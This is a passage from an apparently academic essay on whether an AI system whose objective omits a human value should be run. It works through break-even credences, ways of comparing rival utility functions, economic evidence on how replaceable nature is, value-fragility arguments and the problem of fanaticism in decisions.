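Gollier and Guéant and colleagues put a price on small changes, whereas D is the loss from driving y all the way to its floor. Adding up the marginal value y^−η from y = 1 down to a floor f gives a total loss of

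(f^(1−η) − 1)/(η − 1),

or ln(1/f) when η is 1. This keeps other goods fixed and treats each unit of them as equally valuable throughout. The table applies it to designers who think that y is probably easy to replace and have only a 5% credence that η is as high as 2.

| η | Credence | Loss, floor at 0.1 | Loss, floor at 0.001 | Loss, floor at 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
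| ½ | 30% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1½ | 10% | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 |
| 2 | 5% | 9.0 | 999 | 999,999 |
| Expected loss | | 2.1 | 59 | 50,204 |
| Share from η = 2 | | 21% | 85% | 99.6% |

If a tenth of y must survive, all five hypotheses contribute noticeably to the expected loss, and the designers can reasonably plan around the middle of the range. If only a millionth must survive, large errors in the first four credences would have little effect on the expected loss, but doubling the fifth to 10% would almost double it.

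When the floor is low, designers gain little from a better estimate of the average elasticity and much more from knowing whether η could be as high as 2 or how low y can go. Raising the floor from one millionth to one thousandth cuts the expected loss from 50,204 to 59, even if nobody learns anything about η.

### When the likelier hypothesis should win

Uncertainty about values does not always call for caution. Suppose people care about only one of two goods, x or y, and every unit of that good is worth 1. An AI system has 20 units of resources to divide between them, and its designers are 50.1% confident that x is the one that matters. Putting everything into x has an expected value of 10.02, while an even split has an expected value of 10. The system should therefore ignore y, although y is almost as likely to be what people want.

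Even someone who cares only about y could agree to this in advance, although it looks like a proxy objective gone wrong. Before anyone knows which good will seem more likely, a rule of pursuing that good gives y an even chance of receiving all 20 units. That is as good in expectation as a guaranteed ten units, and better if dividing the resources wastes some of them.

The result depends on value rising in a straight line with amount. If the good that matters is worth the square root of its amount, the best division is almost even, with about 10.04 units for x and 9.96 for y. If it is worth the logarithm of its amount, each good should get a share equal to its credence. Designers with a credence of only 1% in y would give it nothing in the straight-line case, but 0.2 units in the logarithmic case, because leaving it with none would risk an unlimited loss.

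The result also depends on the assumption that every unit devoted to x is unavailable for y. Suppose the system could instead take an action worth 14 if x matters and 12 if y matters. The action's expected value is about 13, which is higher than that of devoting all 20 units to x. A system that pursues only the most likely hypothesis would not choose this action.

Uncertainty can also cancel out when nobody knows in which direction the proxy objective is wrong. *All I know is Goodhart*, an essay on how measures tend to fail once people optimise them, models the true objective as the proxy plus an unknown correction. If every possible correction and its opposite are equally likely, the corrections average to zero, and the best policy is to maximise the proxy as if it were correct. In the example with x and y, driving y to its floor would then be as likely to help people as to harm them by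 the same amount.

Designers usually know more than that. In the essay's example, a factory wants nails but counts straight pieces of metal. The opposite correction would mean that the factory wants even more metal and fewer nails, which nobody would seriously consider. Merely knowing that maximizing a proxy tends to do harm also rules out many corrections and breaks the symmetry. A commenter on the essay points out that knowing one extreme policy is harmful may only lead the system to a different policy that scores almost as well on the proxy and is just as bad. To prevent that, designers need some idea of what they left out.

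## Can rival accounts of our values be put on one scale?

The break-even credences calculated so far depend on the assumption that a unit of utility is worth the same under every utility function. The functions themselves don't justify this assumption, since the zero and unit of each are set only by convention.

The choice of zero is harmless. Adding 100 to the function for the case where y is essential raises the expected utility of every option by 100p, so the options stay in the same order. But if we change that function's unit, by multiplying it by a positive number k, the loss D becomes kD, and the break-even credence becomes

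p* = G/(G + kD).

In the example with the floor at one millionth, G is 9 and D is about 223 under 1 − 1/M. If k is 1, p* is 4%, and if k is one thousandth, p* is 98%. We can get any p* between 0 and 100% by choosing k, even though 1 − 1/M and its multiples describe the same preferences.

Uncertainty about facts does not raise this problem, because a single function scores every possibility. Suppose designers know that the right function is 1 − 1/M but don't know how far y can fall. Running the system gains about 0.68 if the floor is 0.5 and loses 223 if it is one millionth, so they should not run it once their credence in the lower floor exceeds 0.3%. Dividing the function by a thousand shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 0.3%.

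Philosophers face the same difficulty over moral uncertainty, where people are unsure which moral theory is right. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% credence in a theory of strict duties that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are about −101 and −12, so the robot enters the right room, even though it has only 1% credence in the theory that favors that room. Rescaling both theories' scores to the same range would make the robot enter the left room. Szabo and colleagues reject rescaling because they regard the difference in magnitude as part of the theories themselves.

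### Three options on three scales

Suppose the designers can leave the world alone at (1, 1), maximise x, or grow both goods to (10, 10). The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed comparing moral theories by giving each theory's best available option the same top score and its worst the same bottom score. The last two columns of the table follow this convention, with the worst option at 0 and the best at 1.

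| Option | (x + y)/2 − 1 | 1 − 1/M | (x + y)/2 − 1, rescaled | 1 − 1/M, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Maximise x | 9 | −223 | 1 | 0 |
| Grow both | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With equal ranges, maximising x instead of leaving the world alone gains 1 if y is perfectly substitutable and loses 0.996 if y is essential. The break-even credence that y is essential is therefore 1/(1 + 0.996), or about 50%, up from 4%. In effect, equal ranges make a unit of 1 − 1/M worth about a twenty-fifth of a unit of the plain average.

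Another convention equalises the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' scores from their mean. The next table gives the break-even credence between maximising x and leaving the world alone under each convention. The "equal slopes" column repeats the earlier results, which relied on all the functions having the same slopes at the starting point.

| Utility if y is essential | Equal slopes | Equal range | Equal variance |
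|---|---|---|---|
| M − 1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| ln M | 62% | 59% | 56% |
| 1 − 1/M | 4% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last row changes much, and it shows the function for which a modest credence was enough. Equal range and equal variance agree there because the plain average and 1 − 1/M give nearly the same pattern of scores, in which one option is far below two others that are level or almost level. A convention based only on this pattern, regardless of which option scores lowest, has to treat the two functions alike.

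Equal ranges also limit how much each hypothesis can influence the decision. If every function runs from 0 to 1, no two options can differ by more than 1 under any of them, so a hypothesis with credence p can shift the expected comparison between two options by at most p. Under the plain average, maximising x is (jointly) the best option and leaving the world alone is the worst, so the gain is the full 1 and p* cannot fall below 50%, however bad losing y would be. If those were the only two options, p* would be exactly 50%, and the designers would follow whichever hypothesis they thought likelier. Premise 2, that the loss is much larger than the gain, could then never be true.

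### When the worst option has no limit

The ceiling depends on which other options are on the list. A fourth option that nobody would choose, which drives both goods to one millionth, would score about −1 under the plain average and about −1,000,000 under 1 − 1/M. Giving the two hypotheses equal ranges would then compress the differences between the other options under 1 − 1/M, and the loss from maximising x would shrink to about 0.0002. The break-even credence would rise to 99.98%, so adding an option that is terrible on both hypotheses would make it almost impossible to justify stopping the system.

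The worse the extra option is, the closer p* gets to 100%. If utility is unbounded below over the available options, there is no worst option to set to zero, and the convention gives no answer. Equal ranges work worst for the functions that could make a small credence decisive.

Equal variance works better, provided that extreme options get little weight. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give each option a weight, originally so that splitting one option into two near-identical ones would not change the result. If the fourth option has a weight of one in a trillion and the others share the rest equally, p* stays at about 50%. With equal weights it rises to 99.97%, so the result depends mostly on weights that somebody has to choose.

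Even with sensible weights, the variance can be infinite. Suppose x stays at 1 and the options are spread evenly over every level of y between 0 and 1. Then ln M has a variance of ¼, although it has no lowest value. But 1 − 1/M falls so steeply as M approaches zero that its variance is infinite, so this convention fails too.

### Matching small changes at the status quo

Equal slopes is what MacAskill and colleagues call a common-ground account. Such accounts look for a difference between two options that should count equally under both functions, and use it as the shared unit. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli proposed such accounts for moral theories, although Sepielli later withdrew his. Tarsney (2017) also argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that comparisons should draw on the content of theories, not only on the values they assign.

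The approach is most natural when two theories differ on a single point. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, one version of utilitarianism counts only humans, and a second also counts each animal as half a human. If a human life is worth the same under both, a world with 100 humans and 800 animals scores 100 under the first and 500 under the second. Scaling both versions to the same range would cut the value of the 100 humans from 100 to 20 under the second, even though the two versions differ only about animals.

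The basis for a common scale looks even stronger when the rival accounts are guesses about one person's values. The person is currently at (1, 1) and knows what slightly more or less of each good is like there. Both guesses have to fit the person's everyday choices, and they differ on outcomes far from anything the person has experienced. It seems reasonable to assume that a small improvement today matters equally to the person under either guess.

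The person's choices cannot confirm this, because someone to whom everything mattered a thousand times as much would make the same choices. The choices show how much x the person would give up for a unit of y, which is evidence about the ratio of the slopes, but the slopes' absolute size is still a convention.

The result also depends on where we match the slopes. With the same options, matching them at (10, 10) would make the loss under 1 − 1/M count a hundred times as much, and p* would be 0.04%. If we matched them at (0.1, 0.1), p* would be 80%. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this objection with two women whose lives a drug would extend by nine years each. They compare a theory that values total years lived with one that values the square root of each person's years. Both theories hold that saving two women of the same age is twice as good as saving one. If we use the value of saving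 one as the shared unit, the exchange rate between the theories is 9 to 1 when the women are 16 and nearly twice that when they are 64.

Designers can answer that the person actually lives at (1, 1), which is a reason to choose that point over any other. This reply is fair for one person at one time, but it is weaker if the world changes quickly, because the exchange rate would then change even if the person's values did not.

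Matching slopes may also give a different scale for each good. If the rival function is x^0.9 × y^0.1 − 1, its slopes at the start are 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y, whereas the plain average has slopes of ½ for both. Matching the functions on x means multiplying the rival by about 0.56, and matching them on y means multiplying it by 5. Designers would need a reason to think that the person's concern for one of the goods is the same under both functions.

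The same question arises when someone changes their mind. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who used to think human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare and now thinks they are equally valuable. He may have concluded that animals matter more than he thought, or that humans matter less. Similarly, someone who discovers that y is essential might come to value y more, or might decide that x was never worth much without it. The stakes are higher in the first case, though the ranking of outcomes can be the same in both.

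### Equal say

The main argument for equalizing ranges or variances is that it gives each account equal influence. Lockhart compares his equal-range rule to counting each qualified voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voter feels. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this aim, which they call equal say, but argue that equalizing variances achieves it better.

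One argument for scaling theories to equal variance starts from a flat function, which gives every option the same score and so can never affect a choice. The further a function is from the nearest flat one, the more influence it has. If we measure this by straight-line distance, functions at equal distances have equal variances. If we measure it by the largest gap on any single option, they have equal ranges instead, so the argument depends on the choice of distance. A second argument is based on how much a tiny increase in credence in a theory would improve the decision by that theory's own standard. It can be proved that only equal variance makes this improvement the same for every theory.

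They also show that a theory held with low credence can decide the choice despite the ceiling on influence. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If we equalise the theories' ranges over all possible options, the lie is as wrong under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. Her family's lives are a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range, so a 1% credence is far more than enough to forbid the lie. Equalising variance instead gives the theory that forbids lying less weight, because that theory puts nearly every option at one of two extremes.

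The convention's defenders disagree about whether to compare all possible options or only those at hand. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the options at hand, since nobody can survey all the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the wider set, partly because the narrower one can lead to circular choices. With only two options, equal range and equal variance both favour the one that is better on the hypotheses with more total credence. Suppose designers divide their credence equally among three rankings of options A, B and C, from best to worst: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If they compare only the two options at hand each time, they should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with two thirds of their credence in favour.

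Gustafsson raises a related objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Following equal variance over a series of choices can lead to a result with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices would have produced, according to every theory in which the person has any credence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* discusses its author's search for a principled method with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, and concedes that the work failed in a certain sense.

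Equal say is harder to defend for guesses about one person's values. Fairness between voters matters because voters can be wronged, and that reason doesn't apply to guesses. If losing y would in fact devastate the person, designers who want to serve them need to know how devastating it would be, which doesn't depend on how many other catastrophes are among the options.

A better argument for equal ranges in this setting is that a person may be able to care only so much, so that the best and worst things that could happen to them matter equally whichever guess is right. Cross and colleagues' scale from worst to best imaginable outcome would fit this idea. But the argument supports equal ranges over everything that could happen, not over the options at hand. It also requires utility to be bounded, and 1 − 1/M has no lower bound.

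### If no comparison exists

Some philosophers, including James Hudson and Edward Gracely, hold that moral theories can never be compared, and John Broome thinks they almost never can. On this view, k has no correct value, and premise 4 fails because there is no expected loss to calculate.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make such comparisons all the time. We can sensibly say that Laura once thought stealing from big companies was only mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. This reply is stronger for a single person's values than for abstract theories, because it is already about how strongly one person cares. But it holds only if strength of preference can be compared at all, which economists have long disputed.

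They answer the sceptics by comparing value to mass. If everything in the universe were twice as heavy, every object would still balance against the same others, yet many people think the difference would be real. They argue that two theories could likewise rank every option the same way but differ in how much is at stake. They reserve equal variance for cases where no comparison exists, and elsewhere suggest spreading credence over the possible scales.

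If designers split their credence between scales, the result depends on which hypothesis's unit they hold fixed. Suppose they think equal slopes and equal ranges are equally likely to be right. If they hold the unit of the plain average fixed, k is either 1 or about 0.04, and its average of 0.52 gives a break-even credence p* of 7%, much closer to 4% than to 50%. If they instead hold the unit of 1 − 1/M fixed, the gain G is multiplied by either 1 or about 25, and p* is 34%. The designers therefore have to choose a unit before they can average over the scales, and making that choice is the problem they were trying to solve.

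We can make some choices without a common scale. Under both functions, growing both goods is better than leaving the world alone and at least as good as maximising x. No multiplier can reverse either result, so even someone who thinks the functions are incomparable should grow both goods if doing so takes no extra resources.

The scale matters again if including y loses some value. If it loses one unit under either function, the credence needed to justify including y is 0.4% with equal slopes and about 10% with equal ranges, still far below the 50% needed to leave the system switched off.

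## How likely is it that an omitted value is essential?

A break-even credence helps designers only if they can estimate their own credence. They have to judge whether the omitted value is essential and how steeply utility falls as the last of it disappears. Ordinary choices give some evidence about the first question and almost none about the second.

### What choices can reveal

Suppose someone buys both x and y, and M measures how well off the combination leaves them. They do best when the last unit of each good is worth its price. Using the slopes of M from earlier, this means

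x/y = P^σ,

where P is the price of y relative to x and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If both goods cost the same, the person buys equal amounts. If y then doubles in price, someone with an elasticity of 2 buys four units of x for each unit of y, someone with an elasticity of 1 buys two, and someone with an elasticity of ½ buys about 1.4. An observer who watches prices change can therefore estimate the elasticity, and the formula then implies whether y is essential.

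Choices among certain outcomes do not reveal how steeply utility falls, because the utility functions M − 1, ln M and 1 − 1/M, where M = √(xy), rank all such outcomes identically. Starting from one unit of each good, moving 0.1 units from y to x lowers utility by 0.00501, 0.00503 and 0.00504 respectively. But once the AI system has driven y to one millionth of a unit, the three losses differ more than two-hundredfold.

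Only choices between gambles can distinguish the functions. The table gives the highest chance of the bad result that a person would accept in a gamble that otherwise gives the good one. In the last row, the bad result is the level of M that the system leaves behind.

| Gamble, starting from M = 1 | M − 1 | ln M | 1 − 1/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M rises or falls by 1% | 50% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| M doubles or halves | 67% | 50% | 33% |
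| M doubles or falls to 0.0045 | 50% | 11% | 0.2% |

Small gambles are nearly useless for this purpose. Many people have faced a gamble like the one in the middle row, perhaps when changing careers, but their choices would not settle the last row. A utility function could equal 1 − 1/M down to M = ½ and then continue downwards in a straight line. Someone with this function would make the same choices as someone with 1 − 1/M whenever M stays at ½ or above. But their loss when M falls to 0.0045 would be about 3 instead of 223, and the break-even credence in the running example would be 75% instead of 4%.

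### Could losing one value ruin the future?

The best-known argument that some human values are essential is in *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, our dislike of repetition, and so spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Another mind cares about the feeling of discovery or love but not about whether anyone really discovers or loves anything. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky thinks each of these omissions would leave the future worth nothing or close to it, although he does not say this of every human value.

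Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* makes a weaker claim, that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate *most* of the future's expected value. If losing boredom eliminated 90% of the value, and ten times as much of everything else could restore it, boredom would be substitutable.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, discusses an objection from Katja Grace, who also writes on AI risk. She points out that these examples involve a particular kind of small error, in which one value is missing altogether. A person describing a face might forget the nostrils, but a model trained on photographs is more likely to get every feature slightly wrong and still produce something that looks like a face.

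One reply is that fragility measures sensitivity, so asking whether value is fragile makes sense only if we specify how the values change and what happens afterwards. A slightly wrong objective may do little harm if the system pursues it mildly or people can correct it later. The argument here concerns a specific case, in which a value is missing and a capable system optimises the rest. Grace's objection is therefore a reason to expect fewer omissions, but it does not make any particular omission less harmful.

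Carlsmith also sets out a more general argument for fragility, known as extremal Goodhart. Two utility functions may agree closely over the outcomes people normally meet but diverge in the far larger space that extreme optimisation searches. The outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong function may then score no better on the right one than an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anybody. Carlsmith does not regard the argument as conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why the functions diverge. The argument supports premise 1 because it concerns where optimisation leads, but it does not settle whether enough of other goods could make up for a missing value.

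People disagree about which values are essential, even after thinking about it. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that have no contact with reality. To them, neither boredom nor contact with reality is essential. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter accepts that losing a single critical value could ruin everything but is unsure whether humans have any critical values.

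Thought experiments like these are also hard to interpret. To test whether novelty is essential, we should hold it at zero, keep increasing everything else, and ask whether the result ever becomes as good as what we have now. But a universe that replays one experience lacks friendship, growth and unfinished projects as well as novelty, so someone who recoils from it may be reacting to all of those losses.

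Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, models the future's value as a product of factors. According to *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a critical review, each factor runs from just above 0 to 1. This cap makes the model stricter than √(xy), where enough x can compensate for any loss of y unless y falls to zero. If diversity is 0.01, the future cannot be worth more than 1% of the best possible, however well everything else goes. Moderate failings also compound quickly. Ten factors at 0.8 each give a product of about 0.11.

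Adding the factors instead of multiplying them would make none of them essential, so the model is evidence only if people have an independent reason to think that values multiply. The review also objects that a product of positive numbers cannot represent a future that is worse than nothing, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe.

That objection affects the size of the loss. Yudkowsky describes a ruined future as dull and pointless, so its value is about zero, and a product of factors cannot go below zero either. Both cases resemble M − 1, under which the loss cannot exceed 1 and the break-even credence in the running example is 90%. A designer could agree entirely with *Value is Fragile*, have a credence of 80% that the omitted value is essential, and still expect the system in that example to do more good than harm. For the loss to be much larger,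 the future would have to be far worse than an empty one. This is easiest to imagine if the omitted value is the avoidance of suffering, because a future with enough suffering could be extremely bad.

### How replaceable is nature?

Economists have tried to measure how easily other goods can substitute for the services of nature, such as clean air, flood protection and places to walk. These services aren't sold by the unit, so most studies ask people what they would pay for an improvement and compare the answers with their incomes. A 0.5% rise in what people would pay for each 1% rise in income implies an elasticity of substitution of 2, by the same inverse relationship as in Gollier's model.

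Drupp (2016), in *Limits to Substitution Between Ecosystem Services and Manufactured Goods*, collected 18 such estimates. The implied elasticities range from 0.86 to 7.14, and the average of the underlying parameter corresponds to 2.31. Sixteen are above 1, which means the goods are substitutable. The two exceptions are an Italian study of air quality, which inferred values from people's behaviour, and a Swiss study of landscapes, which used votes. Nearly all economists who modelled the environment had assumed an elasticity below 1, and Drupp suggests they did so because they had no measurements.

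*Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp et al., 2025), a much larger survey, supports his conclusion. The published version pools 735 estimates from 396 studies in 74 countries and finds a central elasticity of 1.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.38 to 2.22. The implied elasticity is closer to the dividing line of 1 for some services. It is about 1.3 for climate regulation and 1.15 for spiritual and religious values, though the latter is too uncertain to rule out a value below 1. For the quarter of estimates with the highest incomes, the implied elasticity is about 0.5, also with a wide margin of error.

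An experiment that measured the elasticity directly supports the opposite conclusion. In *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024) gave Germans 30 tasks in which they divided a budget between income and planting forest trees. The price of trees relative to income varied from 0.3 to 3. Some participants had one of their choices carried out, while the others made only hypothetical choices. Among the 1,428 people whose choices were consistent enough to analyse, the median elasticity was about 0.4. Fewer than a quarter treated the two goods as substitutes, and a fifth kept almost the same mix whatever the price. A later version, *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026), reports the same median and a long tail of people who hardly substitute at all.

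Several things might explain the gap. Survey respondents may anchor on a figure that seems reasonable for anyone to pay, which would hide the effect of income and make nature look too replaceable. Germans may be unusual, since an earlier analysis that pooled German surveys also implied an elasticity of about a third. Some participants in the experiment may have liked an even split, which would make trees look harder to replace than they are.

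Another reason to doubt the experimental figure is that, with an elasticity of 0.4, the formula assigns a value of zero to any outcome without trees, however much money comes with it. Hardly anyone would value an outcome that way in a task worth a few euros, especially when Germany's existing forests would still be standing. The formula describes how people respond to prices in the middle of the range, and we shouldn't expect it to describe how they value having no trees.

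Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. Drupp quotes the economists Sterner and Persson, who warn that the least replaceable services will come to dominate the total as they grow scarce, so the average elasticity is the wrong number to use. A person might swap a scenic drive for a better television and still need clean water. How nature is used also matters. *Beneath the Trees* (Benmir, Mori and colleagues, 2025) treats nature as an input to production and finds that the social cost of carbon (the damage from one more tonne of emissions) depends heavily on how easily other inputs can replace nature.

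These estimates all concern nature. No comparable body of estimates exists for autonomy, friendship or diversity of content, so a designer who applies the figures to those values is guessing that they also hold there.

### Refusals to trade

Psychologists call a value protected when people say they would not give it up for any amount of money or other goods. A taboo trade-off offends people by weighing something they hold sacred, such as a child's life, against money. Taken literally, a refusal to trade a value at any price seems to be direct evidence that the value is essential.

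A person's refusal to trade something away may not show that it is essential. A citizen who would never sell a vote objects to selling it, and does not think an election is worthless if one ballot is lost. Someone who would not accept any payment for the loss of a single tree is rejecting even the smallest trade, but a value can be essential and still allow small trades. To find out whether forests are essential, a researcher would have to ask about losing all of them.

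It is also unclear whether people keep to their refusals when something is at stake. In the experiment by Drupp and colleagues, real and hypothetical choices gave similar elasticities, which is mildly reassuring about surveys. But the stakes were low, because the real choices paid for 338 trees at €5 each. The researchers also excluded 110 people who put nearly everything into a single good, because an elasticity cannot be estimated from such choices. That group probably included any participants who held trees sacred.

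Attitudes to death are more informative, because people reveal them whenever they take a dangerous job for better pay or drive across town to save money. If someone who maximises expected utility knowingly accepts a one in 100,000 chance of death for €100, dying can be at most about 100,000 times as bad for them as €100 is good. The same person might still refuse any sum in exchange for certain death, because they could not use the money. Staying alive would then be essential to them, even though the loss from dying is finite.

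Many people who take such risks never weigh them, so their behaviour may reflect inattention. Also, when a person dies, everything they cared about still exists in the world, whereas an AI system that eliminated a value might eliminate it for everyone. The example therefore gives no useful upper bound on how bad that loss might be.

### Which values would be missing?

Even if we knew what share of human values were essential, the values designers leave out might not be typical. One reply to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model accepts their theorem but disputes the assumption that a system can vary each attribute freely, subject only to a limit on resources. In easily reached outcomes, many of the things people care about rise and fall together, as revenue and well-being would if unhappy users clicked on fewer advertisements. It takes a more capable system to raise the values in the objective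 while sacrificing the rest, and this becomes harder as the objective includes more values.

On this view, an incomplete proxy objective still gives good results if its error is within a certain margin, which shrinks as systems become more capable. Meanwhile, designers get better at conveying what people want, partly because capable systems can learn it. Whether important values are still missing when systems become powerful enough to exploit the gap depends on whether the margin shrinks faster than designers improve. The reply does not settle which is faster, but it shows that the theorem alone cannot establish that a serious omission will persist.

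If designers add the most important values first, the credence that a missing value is essential should fall over time, because those left out will tend to be minor. But designers may overlook important values, since people notice what they lack more readily than what they have always had. Sterner and Persson's examples of poorly replaceable services include clean water and pollination, which we take for granted while they are plentiful. Boredom is easy to overlook for the same reason. Nobody thinks to specify that the future should contain more than one experience, because we have never been at risk of having only one.

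The number of omissions matters too, because under the theorem every omitted attribute falls to its minimum. Suppose an objective leaves out ten values, and its designers assign each a 5% chance of being essential. If these possibilities are independent, the chance that at least one value is essential is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 20 omissions, it is about 64%. But the possibilities may well not be independent. If the uncertainty is about whether human values multiply or add, then either all ten are essential or none are, and the chance remains 5%.

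### How far the evidence reaches

The philosophical arguments allow a wide range of credences that a value is essential, and the range differs between values. For consciousness, 50% to 90% seems defensible, because few people see any worth in a universe that nobody experiences. For boredom or contact with reality, 10% to 50% is more reasonable, because people who have considered the question still disagree. These ranges are rough judgements rather than measurements.

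For nature, the range is about 10% to 75%. The lower figure is the share of estimates that implied an elasticity below 1 (two of 18), and the upper figure is the approximate share of participants in the German experiment who did not treat trees and income as substitutes. These shares are not probabilities, but they roughly show how much the answer depends on the method. Refusals to trade do not support any particular figure, because they reflect views about both outcomes and selling.

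These ranges are all above 4%, the credence at which running the system breaks even under 1 − 1/M. But that threshold applies to the credence that the value is essential *and* that utility falls as steeply as 1 − 1/M. If designers divide their credence in "essential" equally among the three functions, and keep the common scale that matches slopes at the starting point, the break-even credence that the value is essential is 11%. If they give 1 − 1/M only a hundredth of that credence and divide the rest equally between the other two, it is 63%. The evidence on substitutability gives no reason to prefer one division over the other.

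Extrapolation is a problem even for the elasticity. In the German experiment, someone with the median elasticity who cared equally about both goods would have chosen between about 0.6 and 1.6 units of income per unit of trees over the whole range of prices. In the running example, the same ratio reaches 20 million. Real declines in nature do not extend the observed range much further. Drupp et al. estimate that the services of nature shrank by about 1% a year between 1993 and 2016, or roughly a fifth in total. They also cite research suggesting that a constant elasticity describes people's preferences poorly once species become scarce.

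Drupp's earlier paper shows how well present conditions can hide an essential value. He supposes that people need 15% of today's ecosystem services to survive, that these services decline by 0.52% a year, and that manufactured goods grow by 1.88% a year. The elasticity starts at 2, so nature looks easy to substitute. It falls below 1 only after 255 years, when about a quarter of the services remain. Today, the survival requirement would raise the yearly growth in the relative value of nature from about 1.04% to 1.08%, which is too small a difference for any existing survey to detect.

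## Is it fanatical to let a small credence decide?

Under ln M and 1 − 1/M, the break-even credence approaches zero as the floor does. If an omitted value could fall without limit, any nonzero credence that it is essential would therefore be enough to keep the system off. Designers could study the value for ten years, cut their credence from 10% to one in a billion, and still decide to leave the system off.

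Every objective also leaves out countless things that almost nobody cares about. Suppose someone claims that the exact arrangement of pebbles on a certain beach is essential, and that disturbing it could cause a loss larger than any number one could name. Designers will think this absurd, but they can't be certain it is false, so they would have to protect the pebbles. If someone else claimed that leaving the pebbles in place would be even worse, the designers would have to move them. Their decision would depend on who described the worst loss, and hardly at all on how plausible the description was.

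Fanaticism is the view that we should accept any finite loss to avoid a tiny probability of an astronomically large one, provided the large loss is large enough. Tarsney (2026) asks whether we should do this in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a precise version for losses, which he calls negative fanaticism. On this view, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some other finite loss so bad that it is better to accept the first for certain than to face that probability of the second.

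### A modest credence or any credence at all

Russell begins with the example of Kayla, who has a slight cough. It is probably an allergy, but it could be COVID-19, and her grandfather will be at her mother's birthday party. She stays home, although she is very likely disappointing her mother for nothing. Few people would call Kayla a fanatic, because infecting her grandfather would be far worse than missing a party, and the chance of infecting him is not remote.

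One version of the argument about omitted values resembles Kayla's reasoning. Designers have a credence of, say, 5% to 30% that the omitted value is essential, and the loss if it is essential is large but finite. They should stop the system if the loss is more than about 2.3 times the gain at a credence of 30%, or more than 19 times the gain at 5%. In the running example, under 1 − 1/M with a floor of one millionth, the loss is about 25 times the gain. Running the system then changes expected utility by −2.6 at a credence of 5% and by +6.7 at 1%, so designers who learn enough to lower their credence from 5% to 1% should switch from stopping the system to running it.

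The other version relies on an unlimited loss, so any credence above zero is enough if the floor is low enough. Under 1 − 1/M, for example, a credence of one in a million is enough if the floor is below about 6 × 10^−16. Only this version is fanatical in the strict sense, because no credence above zero is too small to decide the matter.

A utility function can be fanatical without leading to fanatical choices in any world we might live in. ln M is unbounded below, so in principle any credence can be decisive. But even at the one-atom floor of 10^−80 considered earlier, the break-even credence is 9%. For a credence of one in a million to be decisive, the floor would have to be around 10^−7,800,000. With 1 − 1/M, however, a floor of 10^−80 lowers the break-even credence to about 4 × 10^−39.

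The modest version can turn into the fanatical one if designers are unsure about the floor. Suppose they think the floor is one millionth but have a credence of one in a thousand that it is 10^−16. Under 1 − 1/M, that doubt makes the expected loss about a hundred times larger. Designers with a 5% credence that y is essential would have stopped the system even without this doubt. Those with a 1% credence would have run it, but they now stop it because of a combination of hypotheses they give one chance in 100,000. Designers can find out which version they are relying on by leaving out the remote hypotheses and checking whether the decision changes.

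### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, for 100 years with probability 0.999². With each further trade, he multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but works with a probability below one in 10^21, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

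The same steps work for losses. A 99.9% chance of losing 100 units seems worse than a certain loss of 10, and a 99.8% chance of losing 1,000 seems worse again. If every step makes things worse, then after 50,000 steps a chance of less than one in 10^21 of an enormous loss is worse than the certain loss of 10, and designers facing that chance should give up 10 units to avoid it.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. One is recklessness, which means following the steps to the end. Designers who are reckless about an omitted value hold that any credence in "essential", however small, justifies giving up the system's benefits if the loss is bad enough. People who maximize expected value are reckless about losses exactly when there is no limit to how bad a loss can be, as with ln M and 1 − 1/M.

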